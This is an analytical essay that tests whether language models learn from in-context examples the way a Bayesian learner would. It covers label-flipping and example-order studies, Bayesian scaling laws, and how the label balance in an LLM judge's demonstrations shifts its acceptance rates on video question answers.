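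A small model shows what this reading commits us to. Consider a Bayesian who can tell whether a review is positive but doesn't know how often the labels in this prompt have their usual meaning. Each demonstration is then a coin flip that lands heads if the label is the usual one. With a prior of Beta(20,1), the learner gives these probabilities to the usual label for a new review:

| Demonstrations | Probability of the usual label |
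|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 16 with correct labels | 0.97 |
| 16 with half the labels correct | 0.76 |
| 16 with flipped labels | 0.54 |
| 32 with flipped labels | 0.38 |
| 200 with flipped labels | 0.09 |

This learner uses every label, yet random labels don't change its top answer, so its accuracy stays the same. Min and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a model that makes full use of the labels. But the probability the learner assigns to its top answer should fall as random labels accumulate. Enough flipped labels should reverse its answers, and the order of the demonstrations should make no difference.

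Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fitted in the prompt. Random labels in the demonstrations lowered the log likelihood of the correct answers (log loss with its sign reversed) in nearly every case where the model could do the task at all. For LLaMa-2-70B, it fell on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, and predictions became less certain, but accuracy often changed much less.

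Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed the effect because they measured only accuracy, used 16 demonstrations, and had just one model with more than 20 billion parameters. The number of demonstrations is the least convincing of these reasons, because when Min and colleagues varied it, the loss from random labels mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, although that was also a measure of accuracy. Some individual losses were larger than their averages, including nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

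*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) again found that random labels do little harm to accuracy, this time in newer models. It tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

Models can also learn a labelling that could not have been in their training data. Kossen and colleagues built a dataset from private messages between two of the researchers and asked models which researcher had written each message. All but one did better than chance. A Bayesian learner can do this too, if its prior covers a broad enough range of writing styles. The distinction between identifying a task and learning one therefore depends on how finely the prior divides up the tasks.

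### Flipped labels

Flipped labels give a model an alternative rule to follow, which random labels do not. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class on six two-label tasks and flipped a growing share of the labels. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it, and the accuracy of smaller models barely changed.

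The Bayesian account can accommodate the effect of model size, but it didn't predict it. The Beta(20,1) learner changes its answer after 32 flipped labels and a Beta(40,1) learner does not, so we could say that larger models have weaker priors about what labels mean. Wei and colleagues, however, thought larger models would presumably have stronger priors.

Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy with flipped labels, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. The tuned models were still better at learning labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the ability to learn from demonstrations and, to a greater extent, the use of prior knowledge.

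If the log-loss argument is right, training a model on prompts in which only the demonstrations reveal what the labels mean should make it rely less on the labels' usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports such an experiment, with arbitrary symbols as labels. The tuned models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, even though the symbol tuning included no flipped labels.

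Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the claim about model size. In their experiments, smaller models did respond to flipped labels, and larger ones did not fully overcome their earlier preferences. Accuracy on flipped labels rose above chance, but the predictions then levelled off and remained less certain than those on ordinary labels. At the longest prompts, the entropy of LLaMa-2-70B's predictions was higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones by 0.10 to 1.00 across the nine tasks.

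This plateau is a problem for the Bayesian reading, because the influence of a Beta prior should keep shrinking as flipped labels accumulate. A different prior would produce a plateau. For example, a learner that is certain at least 30% of labels have their usual meaning would never give the flipped label a probability above 0.7, no matter how many it saw. But the only reason to choose that prior is that it produces the observed plateau.

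The plateau may also arise partly because the models Kossen and colleagues used could not process very long prompts. Liu cites work by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in which very large numbers of demonstrations overcame such biases.

When Kossen and colleagues used the labels A and B, the models learned both assignments of labels to classes equally easily, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. A Bayesian learner with no preference between the two assignments would do the same, but so would any other learner that starts with preferences about labels.

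*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) retested flipped labels on open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports that they never learned the inverted rule, with a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero over thousands of predictions. This number is hard to interpret because, in a two-label task, every answer that is wrong under the usual rule is right under the inverted one, and the paper also says the models partly followed the inverted demonstrations. The measure must therefore require more than a correct answer under the inverted rule. The result does suggest that small models still resist flipped labels, as Wei and colleagues found.

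### The order of the examples

The finding that the order of examples matters is older and harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models the same four demonstrations in all 24 possible orders. On film reviews, some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little with order on film reviews (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), but it varied more when the model classified sentences as subjective or objective (7.3 points). Adding demonstrations raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied with order.

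Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found an equally wide range, from 54.3% to 93.4%, for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. They traced much of it to the model's bias towards labels that were more common among the demonstrations and towards labels near the end of the prompt.

A Bayesian who is unsure of the base rate would also favour the more common label. With a flat prior, the expected share of positive reviews after three positive examples and one negative is 0.67. Compared with balanced demonstrations, this adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the log-odds of "positive" for every new review. In at least one prompt, the model's bias looked like such a shift. The model called far too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but raising the threshold to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%. So the model could still tell good reviews from bad, and a suitable correction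 could recover most of the lost accuracy.

The Bayesian account therefore predicts the direction of this bias, at least for a learner who doesn't know that the test set is balanced. Judges show the bias less consistently. Ahmad and colleagues found that a judge accepted more when its demonstrations were weighted towards Yes, but didn't accept less when they were weighted towards No.

The tendency to favour recent labels is harder to explain as Bayesian. When Zhao and colleagues put the negative review last, after three positive ones, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. A Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as independent would have leaned towards "positive" and, whatever the prior, would have given the same answer in every order.

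The best order for labelled examples differs from one model to the next, and most of this variation is probably error. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the orders that suited the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and those that suited the largest one. OpenAI trained the two on the same kind of text, so by the log-loss argument they have nearly the same ideal predictor, and any order effects that came from that predictor should appear in both. A learner that expects the task to drift would favour recent labels, but this doesn't explain why the best order differs between models.

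Kossen and colleagues ran a more controlled test of recency on newer models. They gave a model N demonstrations with ordinary labels and N with flipped labels, with the ordinary ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two kinds alternating. After 2N demonstrations the prompts held equal amounts of evidence for each rule, but the models favoured the rule shown last. This rules out Bayesian inference that assumes one fixed task. It counts less against Bayesian inference that allows the task to change, because labels that flip halfway through a prompt are good evidence of a change. That explanation does not apply to Lu and colleagues' results, because they shuffled ordinary demonstrations, which gives no such evidence.

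*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. It finds that order still has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to identify.

### Identical and nonsense labels

Liu found that labels matter greatly in one task, where models decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations carried the same label, accuracy on items of the other class fell to 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The change was abrupt in Qwen3-8B, which got 42% of the dog descriptions right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and none when all eight were.

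As Liu acknowledges, identical labels are strong evidence that the task is to give the same answer every time. If dogs and cats are equally common, the chance that eight labels in a row are all "cat" is 1 in 256, but it is 100% if the task's answer is always "cat". A learner that gave this constant task a prior probability of 5% would raise it to about 93% after eight such labels. A single "dog" would rule the constant task out. This hypothesis therefore implies a sharp drop between seven and eight "cat" labels out of eight, which a researcher could have worked out in advance. The size of the drop depends on the constant task's prior probability, which nobody knows.

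Liu regards another result as inconsistent with Bayesian accounts such as Xie and colleagues'. When the labels were five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave 42–67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative. But the demonstrations do show which words serve as labels. After eight with nonsense labels and none with "dog", a Bayesian learning the set of labels would also expect another nonsense word.

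Liu's experiments on the networks' activations are harder to count as evidence for or against the Bayesian account. In Llama-3.2-1B, a readout from the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when all the demonstrations had the wrong label. The later layers then replaced that answer. The model could be starting from prior knowledge and then updating on the labels, but the same pattern would appear if the later layers simply copied words from the prompt.

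### What happens as examples accumulate

A stricter test is to predict the whole curve of performance against the number of demonstrations. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive the curve that an ideal Bayesian should follow. Suppose the learner considers M tasks, task m has prior probability ρₘ, and Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to each demonstration. After n demonstrations, the posterior weight of task m is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ, so the probability of the next one is

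p(next | n demonstrations) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ

In the Bayesian account, a low prior on the right task delays the rise in the model's predictions but does not lower the level they eventually reach. Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.05 and gives each demonstration a probability of 0.9, while the wrong task has a prior of 0.95 and gives each demonstration a probability of 0.3. The predicted probability of the next demonstration starts at 0.33 and rises to 0.38 after one demonstration, 0.49 after two, 0.79 after four and 0.90 after eight.

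Arora and colleagues compared this law with two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which has a Bayesian justification. They first trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues. When they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest average error (0.049, against 0.062 for the best alternative). The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five hidden processes, as they were in the training data. This agreement is good evidence because the researchers knew the true prior and did not use it in the fit.

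With real language models, the advantage disappeared. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with up to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were as follows:

| Law | Average error |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.168 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

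The fitted law is also looser than Bayes' rule. It multiplies n by an adjustable coefficient K, to allow for demonstrations that contain several tokens or differ in how informative they are. If K is 0.5, each demonstration counts as half of one, whereas exact updating with the stated probabilities requires K to be 1. The law treats all demonstrations as identical, so a good fit doesn't show whether their order matters.

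de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, looks at the far end of the curve, in a large study that controls for memorisation, changes in the data and the wording of prompts. According to TechTalks (2025), it covers more than 1.8 million predictions by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks have strict formal rules, so the results may not carry over to film reviews. As demonstrations became more numerous, accuracy stopped depending on which model de Wynter used, how the prompt was phrased or how the demonstrations were distributed.

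We'd expect this if the evidence were overwhelming the prior, but most reasonable learning methods would converge in the same way. The other findings fit the Bayesian account less well. The models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of the data, especially when they reasoned step by step. Their accuracy also varied between tasks with similar formal structure. A Bayesian learner could behave like this if its prior favoured superficial patterns or happened to favour some of the tasks, but de Wynter concludes that the models have a limited ability to learn and generalise to unseen tasks.

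### Is the account too flexible to test?

If the Bayesian account can explain every outcome, then no outcome is evidence for it. It has been used to explain why random labels do little harm and why identical labels do a lot, and it can also explain why correct demonstrations might reduce accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the texts of demonstrations while keeping each label correct. Accuracy fell substantially, most of all for smaller models and harder tasks. The researchers suggest that the altered texts change the mixture of evidence the model uses.

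The objection is correct about single predictions. Suppose that the judge in the kite example gives Yes a probability of 0.30 after three Yeses and a No. That looks perverse, but a learner with a prior of Beta(1, 8.33) gives exactly this answer:

(1 + 3) / (1 + 8.33 + 4) = 0.30

We could have matched almost any number by choosing the prior freely, but that choice also affects the learner's predictions for other prompts. The same learner must give Yes a probability of 0.11 with no demonstrations and 0.51 after twelve Yeses and four Noes. A Beta prior has only two adjustable numbers, so the results from two prompts are usually enough to determine it, and the result from a third can contradict it.

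If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, Bayesian predictions satisfy two constraints under every prior, so a researcher can check them without knowing the model's prior. The order of the demonstrations does not affect the prediction, and if we look only at the verdicts, one more Yes never makes the next Yes less likely. If θ is the unknown chance of a Yes, the probability of Yes is E[θ] before the extra Yes and E[θ²]/E[θ] after it. The second value is at least as large because the variance E[θ²] − E[θ]² cannot be negative.

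A defender of the account can still drop the assumption that the examples are independent and choose a likelihood in which order matters. This is legitimate if the defender says beforehand which orders should help and by how much, then applies the same rule to other prompts and to other models trained on similar text. The order effects that Lu and colleagues measured would be a difficult test for such a rule.

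Explanations that rival the Bayesian account can also be flexible, so they need the same scrutiny. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same demonstrations, across six datasets. When the demonstrations were relevant to the query, the language models behaved more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than like logistic regression, which fits one rule to all of them. When the demonstrations were less relevant, the language models did better than both classifiers, probably because they could use what they had learned in training. A nearest-neighbour rule has no such prior knowledge, so this result suggests that prior knowledge plays some role, but it does not show that the models weigh that knowledge against the demonstrations as Bayes' rule requires.

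## How would a Bayesian judge respond to the examples in its prompt?

To tell whether a real judge misuses its demonstrations, we need to know how a Bayesian judge would use them. That depends on what the demonstrations are evidence about.

The examples can give the judge evidence about the standard of acceptance. If "a dog" is accepted in one example where the reference answer is "a puppy", then loose matches probably count, which makes "a toy on a string" more likely to be acceptable. The examples can also give evidence about the base rate, the share of items in the judged population that deserve acceptance. One example is nearly enough to show the output format, but if there are four examples and all are marked "Yes", the judge has to guess whether the other verdict is "No" or "Incorrect". The judge may also have to imitate a particular rater. Three "Yes" verdicts could come from a strict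 rater who saw good answers or a lenient one who saw poor answers, and the judge can tell which only by looking at the answers.

How far the judge should move also depends on its prior. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, describe a safety judge as working out what a request contains and then applying a policy to it, with a prior at each step. They hypothesise that information in the prompt moves the judge a lot where the prior is diffuse and very little where it is sharp. A judge that barely responds to its context may therefore still be following Bayes' rule.

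### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the easiest case to work out. Suppose the judge already knows the standard and the format. Let A mean that the new item deserves acceptance and R that it deserves rejection, let x be the item's text, and let D be the demonstrations. The judge doesn't know the base rate π but has a posterior over it, so

P(A, x | D) = p(x | A) ∫ π p(π | D) dπ = p(x | A) E[π | D]

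The same step for rejection gives p(x | R)(1 − E[π | D]). Dividing one by the other gives the posterior odds of acceptance:

P(A | x, D) / P(R | x, D) = [p(x | A) / p(x | R)] × E[π | D] / (1 − E[π | D])

The first factor is the item's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often acceptable answers look like this one than unacceptable answers do. The second is the odds that correspond to the expected base rate. After three accepts and a reject, a flat-prior judge has an expected base rate of 2/3, as in the coin example, so the second factor is 2. An easy mistake is to average the odds π/(1 − π) instead of the base rate, which would give 4.

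With odds of 2 to 1, the demonstrations double every item's odds of acceptance, and the opposite balance halves them:

| Probability at even base-rate odds | After 3 accepts and 1 reject | After 1 accept and 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

We can also run the calculation backwards. If a judge of this kind gives the kite answer a probability of 0.54 after seeing three Yeses and a No in its prompt, it would have given the answer 0.37 without those verdicts, so it accepts the answer only because of them.

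Using the right base rate makes a judge more accurate. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, correcting the network's probabilities for the true share raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. The correction assumes that the cases within each class look the same as before. Switching to an answering model whose wrong answers were more plausible would break that assumption. The judge's likelihood ratios would then be wrong too, and adjusting the base rate would not correct them.

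### Who chose the label balance?

The factor of 2 depends on treating the four demonstrations as random draws from the population the judge will assess. If the developer instead decided in advance to include three accepted answers and one rejected one, the probability of seeing that balance is 1 for every value of the base rate π, so the posterior over π equals the prior. A judge that knows this should ignore the balance and leave an item at 0.50 unchanged.

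Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, illustrate the point with a guest at a dean's birthday party. Someone guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man there would be wrong to start from the share of each profession among men nationwide, because the dean's guests are not a random sample of that population.

There are good reasons to choose a balance that differs from the population's. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Peaceful pairs are plentiful and mostly uninformative, so a researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. Equal shares are often close to the most efficient design, but half the sample is then at war because the researcher arranged it that way. The true share τ has to come from elsewhere, and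 the correction subtracts one constant from every log-odds:

log[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where ȳ is the share of wars in the sample. With equal shares the constant is about 5.7, so a pair that the uncorrected model puts at 0.50 really has a probability of about 0.003. The same logic applies to a developer who gives a judge two accepted and two rejected answers to show it both sides of the line.

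Developers often choose demonstrations less carefully. Ahmad and colleagues note that developers usually pick demonstrations to illustrate good answers, or take them from a strong system's output, and that most carry an accept label. A judge that treats them as random draws will overestimate how often answers are acceptable.

Most prompts don't state how the developer chose the demonstrations, so a Bayesian judge would have to average over the possibilities. If, after seeing the balance, it considered random sampling and deliberate choice equally likely, its expected base rate would be halfway between 2/3 and 1/2. That gives odds of 1.4 to 1, which would move an item's probability from 0.50 to 0.58.

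People respond to the sampling process, but imperfectly. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students to estimate the probability that a person was an engineer from a short personality description. Some students learned that 30% of the descriptions were of engineers, and others 70%. When the researchers only stated that they had picked the descriptions at random, the two groups' average estimates differed by 9.8 points. When the students drew the descriptions from an urn themselves, the difference was 17.3 points. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means following Bayes' rule, this was an increase from 0.35 to 0.63. In *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments* (Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1999), participants instead relied too heavily on their samples. They sampled cases by outcome, which made a rare outcome look common, and then reported the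 sample proportions fairly accurately without allowing for how they had obtained them.

A Bayesian judge would treat its own earlier verdicts differently from labels that a person supplied. Suppose the judge gave an item a 0.54 probability of being acceptable and answered Yes, and that Yes now appears in its prompt. The verdict adds no evidence, so a Bayesian would count the item as 0.54 of an accept and 0.46 of a reject when estimating the base rate.

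### Learning the standard from chosen examples

When someone chooses the examples deliberately, the label balance is weaker evidence about the base rate, but the answers can tell the judge more about the standard. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways a learner's examples might arise. In weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then labels them. In strong sampling, someone draws items at random from those that fit the concept. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks the items that will help the learner most.

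Suppose 20 of every 100 answers to video questions match the reference almost word for word, 40 match it loosely and 40 are wrong. A strict standard accepts only the 20 close matches, while a lenient one also accepts the 40 loose matches. The judge starts with equal probability on the two standards and is then shown three accepted answers, all close matches.

Under weak sampling, these examples are equally likely whichever standard is right, so the odds stay even. Under strong sampling, each accepted answer is certain to be a close match if the standard is strict, but has a one in three chance of being a close match if the standard is lenient. Three such answers therefore favour the strict standard by 27 to 1. For the same prompt, the probability that "a toy on a string", a loose match, deserves acceptance is 0.50 under weak sampling and 0.04 under strong sampling.

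A helpful teacher leaves stronger evidence still. *Showing versus Doing* gives the usual formula, in which a teacher shows example d to convey concept h with probability

P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)^α

Here P(h | d) is the learner's belief in the concept after seeing the example, and a larger α means a more helpful teacher. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws of even numbers, but only the second would teach a learner the concept.

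Suppose the developer shows the judge a single accepted answer. If the standard is lenient, a loose match would prove it to the judge, while a close match would leave the judge at even odds between the two standards. A lenient developer would show a close match one time in three if α is 1 and one time in nine if α is 3. A strict developer could only show a close match. One close match therefore favours the strict standard by 3 to 1 if α is 1, the same as under strong sampling, and by 9 to 1 if α is 3.

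People who write examples do behave somewhat like this. For *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 online workers to teach rules about strings of characters, such as the rule that a zip code has five digits. The workers wrote roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and often made a negative one by slightly changing a positive one, such as 1234 after 12345. Groups of similar strings started with a positive example 102 times and with a negative one 28 times. So the order was not arbitrary, and a Bayesian who knew how people teach would use it. Ouyang and Frank also built a learner that reasoned about the teacher's choices. It did at least as well as one that assumed weak sampling, and far better under some settings.

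Language models probably do not reason this way unprompted. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) told five models, including GPT-4o, that a computer program had produced a few numbers, and asked whether it would also produce others. If a program produces 2, 16 and 4, strong sampling favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1, because only 7 of the numbers up to 100 are powers of two and 50 are even. The models showed no clear preference for the narrower rule as examples accumulated. They did prefer it when the prompt listed the properties of each number, and GPT-4o's answers then matched people's almost perfectly. The models could apparently use the coincidence once the prompt included the candidate rules. A developer who wants a judge to infer a standard from demonstrations may therefore get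 better results by listing the possible standards in the prompt.

### Predictions that a real judge could fail

The base-rate calculation gives definite predictions for a judge that treats its demonstrations as random draws, knows the standard and starts from a flat prior. They are simplest in log-odds. After s accepts and f rejects,

log-odds of acceptance = log likelihood ratio + log[(1 + s)/(1 + f)]

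*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures belief changes on this scale because the result does not depend on the model's initial belief.

The order of the demonstrations should have no effect, since only s and f appear in the formula.

A given balance of accepts and rejects among the examples should shift every item's log-odds by the same amount, so it should change the probability most for uncertain items. Three accepts and one reject add 0.69 to the log-odds, which raises a probability of 0.50 by 17 points and one of 0.95 by about 2 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, this changes the verdict only on items that would otherwise have had a probability between 0.33 and 0.50.

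Because the flat prior is symmetric, opposite balances of accepts and rejects should shift the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts, here +0.69 and −0.69. An asymmetric prior can produce unequal shifts. If a judge instead believes that the share of good answers is either 50% or 95%, and that the two are equally likely, three accepts and a reject raise its log-odds by 0.71 compared with a balanced prompt, because they make the high share plausible. One accept and three rejects lower them by only 0.06, because a balanced prompt has already nearly ruled out the high share. Unequal shifts would therefore be evidence against the flat prior but not against Bayes' rule.

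Acceptance rates are a poor test of this symmetry. If 30 items in 100 lie just below the cut-off and two lie just above it, a shift towards acceptance could add 30 acceptances, while an equal shift towards rejection could remove only two. Ahmad and colleagues found a one-sided effect in acceptance rates, but they did not record the log-odds that would show whether the underlying shift was also one-sided.

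The shift should also grow with the number of demonstrations, but only up to a limit. If 90% of the demonstrations are accepts, the odds are 5 to 1 after ten demonstrations and 7.7 to 1 after 50, and they never exceed 9 to 1.

For a Bayesian judge, the log-odds between two standards grow without limit, in proportion to the number of equally informative examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the growth in real language models as slower, in proportion to N^(1−α) for N examples. If α were 0.5, 16 examples would count as four. Exact Bayesian inference would not discount independent examples in this way, but some discount would be reasonable under a prior in which the examples tend to resemble one another.

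A surprising label should also shift a Bayesian judge's expectations more than an expected one. After three accepts and a reject, another accept multiplies the odds of an accept by 1.25, while another reject divides them by 1.5. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, on four two-class datasets, examples with more surprising labels shifted the model's class prior further towards those labels.

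The most informative test would vary the prompt's description of how the demonstrations were chosen. A Bayesian judge should show the full shift if told that the demonstrations are a random sample of the items to be judged, but the part due to the base rate should disappear if it is told that the developer fixed the balance of labels in advance. A judge that shifted by the same amount in both cases would be responding to the labels without accounting for what they are evidence of.

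### Coherent but wrong, incoherent but accurate

A judge is coherent if it is exactly Bayesian, and accurate if its verdicts match what the items deserve. Passing every test above would be evidence that a judge is coherent, but not that it is accurate.

A coherent judge can go wrong because of a bad prior. Suppose a judge's prior for the share of acceptable answers is Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 90%, but only 25% of answers in the population are acceptable. After four representative demonstrations, one accept and three rejects, the judge's base-rate odds are still 10 to 4 in favour of acceptance. It would need 16 demonstrations in the same proportion to reach even odds.

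Unrepresentative examples can cause errors even when a judge's prior is reasonable. Suppose 30% of answers deserve acceptance, and 20 in every 100 are borderline, with a likelihood ratio of 1. After three accepts and a reject, the flat-prior judge accepts all 20 borderline answers and gets 14 wrong. A judge using the true base rate would reject them all and get six wrong. The eight extra errors come entirely from the examples. Random selection can also produce such a set. If half of all answers were acceptable instead, four randomly drawn examples would include three or more accepts 31% of the time.

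Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell likewise argue in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* that many of people's apparent errors of reasoning are sound inferences from biased samples. The urn experiment contains an odd example, in which the researchers faked the draw that the students watched by putting the same description on every sheet in a given urn. The students' estimates came closer to Bayes' rule because they trusted the draw.

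Incoherence, on the other hand, can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose a judge's probabilities are otherwise right, but its log-odds rise or fall by 0.3 depending on which demonstration comes last. This violates exchangeability, yet it can change the verdict only on items with a probability between 0.43 and 0.57. If 4% of items fall in that range, at most 4% of verdicts change. Each changed verdict is at most 15 percentage points less likely to be right, so the total loss of accuracy is at most 0.6 points. Ignoring the base rate altogether can also do little harm when most items are clear. The uncorrected network that Saerens and colleagues tested was off by 40 points on the class proportions but lost only about four points of accuracy.

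Whether an error of this size matters depends on what the developer wants from the judge. A constant shift in log-odds never changes how the judge ranks answers, but it can badly distort the reported share of acceptable ones. If a coherent judge has the wrong base rate, its error in log-odds is the same for every item, so a developer who learns the true base rate can remove the error by subtracting one number. An incoherent judge may make fewer mistakes, but its errors can change with each prompt, so a correction that works for one prompt may not work for the next.

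## How far do verdicts move when the labels in the prompt change?

Two experiments from 2026 kept the judged items the same and changed the earlier verdicts in the prompt. In one, demonstrations with three accepts and one reject raised a judge's acceptance rate by up to 31 percentage points over balanced sets. The other tested 12 models with longer runs of earlier verdicts and found average shifts of 5 to 11 points, but even their direction is uncertain.

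### Four demonstrations for a video judge

Ahmad and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to judge answers about short videos. Their main test covered 200 questions from NExT-QA, where reference answers are often phrases, and 200 from MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. The judge saw the same answers in every condition, so only its demonstrations could change a verdict. Two people also assessed every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

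The demonstrations came from NExT-QA's training questions, and the researchers used the same sets for both datasets. The table gives the results, with the false accepts (answers that the judge accepted and people rejected) before the false rejects:

| Demonstrations | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: errors | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 rejects | 58.0% | 33 and 30 | 64.0% | 31 and 30 |
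| 2 accepts, 2 rejects (set A) | 55.5% | 40 and 42 | 61.5% | 35 and 39 |
| 2 accepts, 2 rejects (set B) | 55.0% | 33 and 36 | 66.0% | 32 and 27 |
| 3 accepts, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 and 7 | 83.0% | 52 and 13 |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With the accept-heavy set, the judge accepted 94% of the good NExT-QA answers but rejected only 24% of the bad ones. A developer who checked only how often the judge agreed with people would have missed the problem, because agreement on NExT-QA was 63.5%, compared with an average of 62% for the two balanced sets. On both datasets, about half of the extra acceptances were right, so they removed roughly as many errors as they added. But they also raised the answering model's reported accuracy by 31 points on NExT-QA and 19 on MSVD-QA, and a developer would need to know the judge's error rates to correct those figures.

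### Would a Bayesian judge do this?

For the flat-prior judge of the previous section, a set of three accepts and one reject doubles every answer's odds of acceptance. This would add about 61 acceptances among the 200 NExT-QA answers only if about 61 of them had a probability of acceptance between 0.33 and 0.50 under a balanced prompt. A set of one accept and three rejects would halve the odds and reverse the verdict on answers between 0.50 and 0.67, but the judge actually accepted slightly more NExT-QA answers with that set than with the balanced sets. The flat-prior explanation therefore requires nearly a third of the answers to lie just below the cut-off and almost none just above it. This is possible but unlikely, and MSVD-QA would need a similar gap.

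The prior split between base rates of 50% and 95% removes part of the difficulty because it makes the response one-sided. But its upward shift is only 0.71 in log-odds, so it would still require many answers clustered just below the cut-off.

If one of the accepted answers in the accept-heavy set matched the reference only loosely, the judge may also have learned a looser standard from it. The shift could then be much larger than label balance alone would justify. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the labels, because it has only one accept-heavy set.

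Ahmad and colleagues suggest instead that the judge already leans towards acceptance. Accept-heavy examples would add to this lean, while reject-heavy ones would first have to cancel it. However, a lean alone would make the response one-sided only if few answers lay just above the cut-off. With the balanced sets, the judge also showed no such lean on NExT-QA, where it accepted slightly fewer answers than people did.

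That last comparison depends on who settled the disagreements. The two people disagreed on 30 of the NExT-QA answers, and Claude sided with the more lenient one. If the stricter person's labels had been used each time, the human acceptance rate would have been 41.5%, and the judge would have looked about 14 points too lenient even with balanced demonstrations. The jump to 86% would remain whichever person's labels were used.

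### How much rests on one set of examples

The accept-heavy set differs from the others in its questions as well as its labels. It has two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets have one about timing and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this explains the jump, because acceptance rates differed by only about nine points between types of question. But that figure is for the questions being judged, so it doesn't show how much the questions in the demonstrations matter. The MSVD-QA result doesn't rule out this explanation either, because it tests new answers with the same four demonstrations, and anything peculiar about those demonstrations would affect both datasets.

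The judge was also weak. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, whereas the two people reached about 0.69 with each other. When many answers are hard for a judge to classify, more of its verdicts are probably borderline and easily changed, so a stronger judge's verdicts might move less.

A further test used one demonstration instead of four. The acceptance rate was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when the demonstration was an accept than when it was a reject. The direction supports the main result, but there were only two sets of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the accept sets gave a slightly lower rate (58.4%) than one of the reject sets (58.7%).

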